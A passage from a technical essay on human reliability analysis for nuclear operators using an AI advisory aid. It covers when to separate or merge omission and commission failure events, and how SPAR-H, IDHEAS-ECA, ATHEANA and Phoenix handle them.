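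They set every human error probability to 1 before deciding which paths to discard, because paths too rare to matter at the original probabilities can become dominant when those probabilities rise. This precaution is useful for any sensitivity check. The cooling tree leaves out the path in which operators close the valve while the aid is silent. At a probability of 0.001, that path would add 1.3% to the risk, and most analysts would drop it. At 24 times that probability, it would add 30%.

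Commission errors had a negligible effect on risk at Oconee, even when Samanta and colleagues raised their probabilities. They explained that these errors were so unlikely that other errors still masked them, and they acknowledged that risk models treated omissions better than commissions. At the Swiss plant that Podofillini and colleagues studied, the leading omission and commission errors carried about equal risk. Neither result establishes how much commission errors would contribute to risk when operators use an aid. Without advice, operators may mistakenly close the quench valve in one cooling failure out of 1,000. In the cooling example, the aid recommends closing it in one demand out of 100, and operators then do so 30% of the time. This triples the overall probability of the error, even if operators never make it at any other time.

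## Deciding when to separate the events and when to merge them

The cooling example has only three human failure events because its aid has only three states. A real aid could produce dozens of combinations of aid state and operator response, and no plant will have data on all of them. Reliability analysts will have to merge some combinations in the risk model, but they disagree about how much a single human failure event should cover.

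### Failed objectives and failed tasks

Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022) write in *The Human Failure event* that the field has never agreed on what a human failure event is. Analysts who use THERP study single tasks and call a failed task a human error. Most later methods use human failure events but leave analysts to choose the scope of each one. One set of studies compared 13 methods and had to give every team the same events in advance. The teams' probabilities still varied considerably, even between teams using the same method.

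Paglioni and colleagues propose a hierarchy with the crew's objectives at the top, the functions that achieve them in the middle, and individual tasks at the bottom. In this hierarchy, a human failure event is the failed state of an objective. They compare this to a pump, whose objective is to run and which can fail to run.

Under this definition, no human failure event occurs when an operator misreads the flow gauge but starts the standby pump because the aid recommends it. The operator has failed a task but still achieved the objective. "Operator does not check the aid's advice" is likewise only a failed task.

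The definition is less clear about the omission and commission events. If an analyst names two objectives, "restore cooling" and "keep the quench available", the events are failures of different objectives. If the analyst names only "prevent overheating", both events are failures of that objective. Paglioni and colleagues accept that one objective can have several distinct human failure events, so the analyst may separate the two events in either case but does not have to.

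Two details of their proposal work poorly for an operator with an aid. They recommend using the objective as the basic event because it either succeeds or fails, but an objective that can fail in two ways with different results needs a third branch. They also define the failure as starting with an "erroneous, unintentional action", but an operator who follows wrong advice closes the valve on purpose, and one who trusts a silent aid takes no action. The ASME definition covers both cases because it includes inaction as well as inappropriate action.

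### Starting from the risk model or from the tasks

The starting point also affects which events an analyst finds. In *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, Boring and Joe (2014) explain that analysts who start from the risk model look through the procedures for steps that could go wrong, so they find skipped steps more easily than harmful extra actions.

In the cooling example, an analyst who starts from the risk model would find the omission event quickly, because operators start the standby pump by hand. The quench works automatically during a cooling failure, so the analyst might list only its equipment faults. Starting from the operator's tasks, such as reading the aid's message and acting on it, would reveal the commission event. But it would also add many small failures to the list, such as not opening the screen that shows the quench-line pressure, and the analyst would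 have to decide which of them lead to the loss of a function.

Dividing an event too finely can also make its estimated probability too low. Boring and Joe describe a European benchmark exercise from the 1980s in which several teams analysed the same human failure event. Teams that broke it into smaller parts got lower probabilities. The organisers thought these were unrealistic because the teams had not accounted well for dependence between the parts.

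The same thing could happen with the omission event. Suppose an operator can notice the fall in flow from the flow reading, the temperature reading or an hourly log, and misses each one 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives a failure probability of 6.4%. But if the operator tends to skip all three together because the aid has reported nothing, the probability is close to 40%. Splitting the event into three parts is safe only if the analyst also models that shared cause.

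Boring and Joe also point out that analysts who start from hardware tend to miss latent errors, which are mistakes by designers, managers or maintenance staff that cause harm only later. In an NRC study of significant events at nuclear plants, latent errors appeared four times as often as errors by operators at the controls. With an AI aid, a latent error might be an engineer setting the leak threshold too low. In the event tree, that mistake raises the probability of wrong advice. It should not be part of the operator's event, because training the operator would not correct it.

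### Reasons to keep the events separate

The main reason to separate the omission and commission events is that their consequences differ. Merging them can even reverse a decision. In the cooling example, an analyst who merged every operator failure into one event and assumed a working quench would conclude that the aid makes the plant safer, when the full tree shows that it makes the plant less safe.

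Recovery also differs between the two errors. An operator who has missed the fall in flow has not settled on an explanation, so a temperature alarm at minute 9 may be enough to make them check the panel. An operator who has closed the quench valve because of a supposed leak may take the same alarm as further evidence of the leak. To recover, this operator must abandon that diagnosis and then either reopen the valve or start the pump.

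The two events also need different remedies. A low-flow alarm that works independently of the aid would help with the omission event, and an interlock that keeps the quench valve open while the vessel is heating up would prevent the commission event. Halving the omission probability would cut accidents by only about 1%, whereas halving the valve closures would cut them by 47%, as found earlier. The plant could not see this difference if the events were merged. Skitka's training reduced only commission errors, which also suggests that one remedy may not work for both.

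### Reasons to merge them

The best argument for merging is the lack of data. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, attributes much of the difficulty of human reliability analysis to a shortage of validated models and data, and lists the treatment of errors of commission among the field's research gaps. Every new event needs its own probability, and an analyst without evidence for it will probably rely on judgement.

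In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) calculated the uncertainty in error probabilities derived from an invented dataset with the same structure as the NRC's human error data. In their three test cases, the 95th percentile was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They report that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 when fewer than three data entries support a condition. These are preliminary results from a simplified model, but an AI aid is likely to create conditions with few or no entries.

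Splitting an event makes each failure rate more uncertain when the same trials must be divided among the new events. Suppose operators fail in 12 of 40 simulator trials. The failure rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 47%. If the analyst divides the trials equally among four events and each has three failures in ten, the interval for each event is about 7% to 65%. Entering 30% for all four events would imply much more precision than the data support.

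Merging adds no data. If the four failures have the same consequence, the analyst needs only their combined rate, and the 40 trials are enough to estimate it. If one of them disables the quench, the analyst needs that event's own rate, which the data place only somewhere between 7% and 65%. The analyst can carry this range through the calculation to see whether it matters, whereas a merged figure of 30% would hide it.

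### Whether a shared cause justifies merging

Another argument for merging comes from psychology. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention plays a central role in both, and that automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors. An analyst might reason that the model should represent one lapse of attention as one event.

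Engineers model hardware components separately even when one cause can disable several of them. If a flood could disable both the standby pump and the quench, the analyst would keep both in the model and add the flood as a cause that affects each. They stay separate because losing each one has its own consequences, and each can also fail for other reasons.

The same approach works for attention. Suppose operators come to trust the aid more and become twice as likely to make either error in the cooling example. Their error probability rises from 10% to 20% when the aid is silent, and from 30% to 60% when it wrongly advises closing the valve. Accidents would roughly double, and the commission event would account for 97% of the increase. A merged model with a working quench would predict a rise of only 60%, and its initial accident estimate would already be far too low.

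A shared cause is a reason to vary the two events' probabilities together when testing how uncertain inputs affect the result. It can also justify using the same evidence about workload or trust to estimate both. It justifies merging the events only when their consequences are also the same. For example, an operator leaves the pump off with the quench in service whether they trust a frozen display or a working aid that has missed the event.

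The two kinds of error may not have entirely the same cause, because inattention does not explain the strong form of automation bias, in which the operator has seen the contradicting evidence.

### How existing methods would treat the two events

An analyst will usually have to fit these events into an established method, and the three most relevant NRC methods each present different difficulties when operators use an AI aid.

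In SPAR-H, analysts start with a standard error probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions. They can define human failure events as they like, so they can enter missed events and wrong advice separately, but the multipliers are a problem. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that an analyst could include an AI system under the factors for the human-machine interface, complexity or training, but warn that the values for these factors were not set with AI in mind.

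In the cooling example, the aid's silence raises the probability of leaving the pump off from 3% to 10%, a factor of about 3. If unaided operators close the valve once in 1,000 demands, wrong advice raises the probability of closing it to 30%, a factor of 300. An analyst who rated the aid once and applied the factor of 3 to both events would set the probability of closing the valve about 100 times too low.

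SPAR-H also gives credit for recovery when operators have spare time, multiplying the error probability by 0.1 for "extra time" and by 0.01 for "expansive time". Spare time helps an operator who knows something is wrong, but it may help much less if the operator believes the cooling is fine because the aid is silent.

IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method, has the clearest rules for separating events, but several NRC reports have similar names and are easy to confuse. NUREG-2256, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (October 2022), documents the method, and NUREG-2198 describes the general methodology behind it. NUREG-2199, *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) for Nuclear Power Plant* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017), covers trained control-room crews making required responses while the reactor is at power. Closing the quench valve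 is never a required response to a cooling failure, so the commission event is outside the scope of the 2017 report.

In IDHEAS-ECA, analysts model an error of commission explicitly if it has a cascading effect on the accident. They do not need to if it only affects the operator's performance, for example by adding to the workload. Closing the quench valve therefore gets its own event. If an operator rejects the advice but spends four minutes inspecting the quench line, analysts do not add a separate event. They treat the lost time as one of the conditions for the event of leaving the pump off.

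The method also has rules against splitting too far. Analysts begin by treating the whole human failure event as one critical task, and divide it only when the influences on performance differ between its parts. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator using IDHEAS-ECA. It listed six human failure events, and two experts in the method judged this list too detailed. They explained that analysts commonly model cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as one event, because operators alternate between the two actions and each affects the other. The experts considered two more of the six to be part of the same event.

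By that reasoning, an analyst could merge two failures on the commission path. Operators have a 30% probability of closing the valve, and half of those who close it also leave the pump off. A single event, "operator follows leak advice and loses both quench and standby cooling", would have a probability of 15% and always end in overheating. The result is the same, but the analyst could no longer test a remedy that affects only one of the failures.

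IDHEAS-ECA has weaknesses for both events. Analysts define a human failure event as beginning with a cue, but the omission event occurs because the expected cue, the aid's message, never comes, so the analyst has to name the flow reading as the cue instead. Hildebrandt and Arigi's experts said that risk analysts typically credit only the cues that the procedures identify. If the plant's procedure mentions the aid's message and not the flow reading, an analyst who followed that practice could not credit operators with noticing the fall in flow themselves, as Skitka's students often did.

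For the commission event, the cue is the wrong advice, and success means leaving the valve alone. The error data may not cover this situation. When an influence on performance has no quantitative data, the NRC raises the error probability by 10% or 20%, but notes that the true effect could be larger or smaller. A 20% increase would raise a probability from 0.1% to 0.12%, whereas the probability in the cooling example is 30%. The method also allows credit for recovery but provides no numbers for it.

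ATHEANA suits the commission event best, because wrong advice is the kind of error-forcing context that its analysts look for. They can also treat the aid's silence as an error-forcing context, with leaving the pump off as the unsafe action. Paglioni and colleagues point out that the method does not specify how broad a human failure event should be, so two teams could still divide the same accident differently. The probabilities come from expert judgement, and few experts have watched operators work with a particular aid. Because ATHEANA takes a lot of work, a plant would probably reserve it for the commission event and use a simpler method for the rest.

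### Aids that change after the analysis

Skogstad and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies however the analyst divides the events. These methods are static, meaning the analyst describes a situation once and assigns it a probability. An AI system may learn and change, so an analysis of its behaviour soon becomes outdated. Systems with millions or billions of parameters may also fail in ways that nobody expected. Operators change too. As they rely more on the aid, they may lose skill and stop supervising it, until they no longer take part in the decisions, without anyone intending this.

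They suggest that analysts could use dynamic or computation-based methods, in which a computer simulates the plant and the operator over time. In the cooling example, a simulated operator might close the valve at minute 3, notice the normal pressure at minute 7 and reopen the valve at minute 9. A static tree cannot represent this sequence unless the analyst adds a branch. Over thousands of runs, a simulation could also represent an operator whose trust grows with each correct message.

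A simulation would still need an estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice, and there is no more data for a simulated operator than for an event tree. The analyst would also have to sort the results by which function was lost, and so would still have to decide how finely to divide them. Dynamic methods would mainly improve the treatment of timing and recovery. A plant can meet part of the objection more easily by freezing the aid's software between reviews and repeating the analysis when it changes, although it then loses whatever the aid might have learned between reviews.

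Skogstad and colleagues note that AI is easier to include when analysing a past accident, because the outcome and the behaviour of every system are already known. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, a 2026 conference paper by Jafarli and Al-Douri, analyses the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 using Phoenix, a newer method that traces crew failures through networks of causes. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

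The crew cut power to the system MCAS was using, but they had left the automatic throttle on, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the trim by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final descent. In HRA terms, leaving the throttle on was an error of omission and restoring the power was an error of commission. The first error made restoring the power tempting, so a useful model would treat the two as separate but linked events.

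Jafarli and Al-Douri divided the accident into five checklist tasks and found eight human failure events in them, caused by 13 occurrences of seven types of crew failure. Paglioni and colleagues would probably count fewer, because they describe human failure events in Phoenix as failed objectives, and most of the eight are failed tasks that contributed to losing control of the aircraft. Even analysts using the same method can therefore choose different levels of detail.

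The paper offers limited help with advisory aids because MCAS moved the aircraft's controls itself and gave the pilots no advice. Jafarli and Al-Douri also leave defining failure modes for AI systems and estimating their probabilities to future work. An analyst would therefore still need a list of aid states, such as the one developed here for the cooling example, before using Phoenix for the operator's part.

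### A rule for merging

These arguments support merging two events only if their consequences, recovery and conditions all match, or if a bounding value for the merged event would not change the decision.

To see why the consequences must match, let events *A* and *B* occur with probabilities *p_A* and *p_B* per demand, and lead to an accident with probabilities *q_A* and *q_B*. A merged event has a single accident probability *q*, so the merged model is wrong by

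$$p_A\,(q - q_A) + p_B\,(q - q_B)$$

If *q_A* and *q_B* are equal, setting *q* to that value removes the error. If they differ, any given value of *q* gives the right total for only one ratio of *p_A* to *p_B*, which is why the merged model missed most of the effect of retuning the aid. Consequences here include effects on later events in the tree as well as the final outcome.

Merged failures must have the same recovery because a new alarm or procedure might help operators recover from one failure and not the other, and *q_A* and *q_B* would then differ. Merging failures with different conditions causes less trouble at first, since the analyst can add *p_A* and *p_B* correctly. But the analyst cannot update the total when one condition changes, and a reviewer cannot tell what it represents.

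The table applies the rule to four pairs of events from the cooling example.

| Pair of events | Consequence | Recovery | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator follows "close the quench valve" or "isolate the quench line" | Same | Same | Same, if operators follow both about as often | Merge |
| Aid misses the fall in flow, or its display freezes at normal values; pump stays off | Same | Same, if the panel still works | Same, if the operator cannot tell the difference | Merge |
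| Aid is silent, or reports "no action needed"; pump stays off | Same | Different, because a false report gives a reason to stop looking | Different | Separate, unless a bound settles the decision |
| Aid is silent and pump stays off, or aid gives wrong advice and operator closes the valve | Different | Different | Different | Separate |

The third pair shows how a bound works. Suppose the aid is silent in 4% of demands, reports "no action needed" in 1% and advises closing the valve in another 1%. The accident probability would be about 0.0020 per demand if operators always left the pump off in the first two states, and about 0.0015 if they never did. Without the aid it is 0.0003, assuming that unaided operators never close the valve. The aid increases the risk in either case, so the analyst can merge the two events without studying how they differ.

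If the developer changes the aid so that it gives correct advice where it used to advise operators to close the valve, the same two assumptions give 0.00055 and 0.00005. The unaided 0.0003 lies between them. The aid is an improvement only if operators leave the pump off in fewer than about half of the demands where the aid is silent or falsely reassuring. Skitka's students missed 41% of unannounced events, which is too close to half to assume the aid helps. The analyst now has to separate the events and estimate each one, although the operators and the two states have not changed.

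The choice of bound also depends on what the analyst wants to show. An analyst can assume the worst about operators to show that an aid is safe enough, but must make the most favourable assumption about them to show that the aid is worse than no aid.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who receives a finished model could check the following points:

- Does each event's name include the aid state, the operator's response and the function lost?
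- Is each event a lost function, or only a failed task such as not checking a gauge?
- Did the analyst look for harmful actions by starting from the operator's tasks as well as from the equipment?
- For each event, did the analyst record the cue, the time available, what counts as success and what happens on failure? When the aid is silent, what is the cue?
- For each merged event, which accident probability did the analyst use, and is it right for every failure included?
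- Would the same new alarm, interlock or training help with every failure in a merged event?
- Where the analyst split an event into parts and multiplied their probabilities, what prevents one mistaken belief from causing all the parts to fail?
- If the analyst used a bounding value, which decision was it for, and does it err on the side that makes that decision harder to justify?
- Did the analyst raise the omission and commission probabilities together to test the effect of greater trust in the aid?
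- Which version of the aid's software does the analysis cover, and who will reopen the merged events when it changes?
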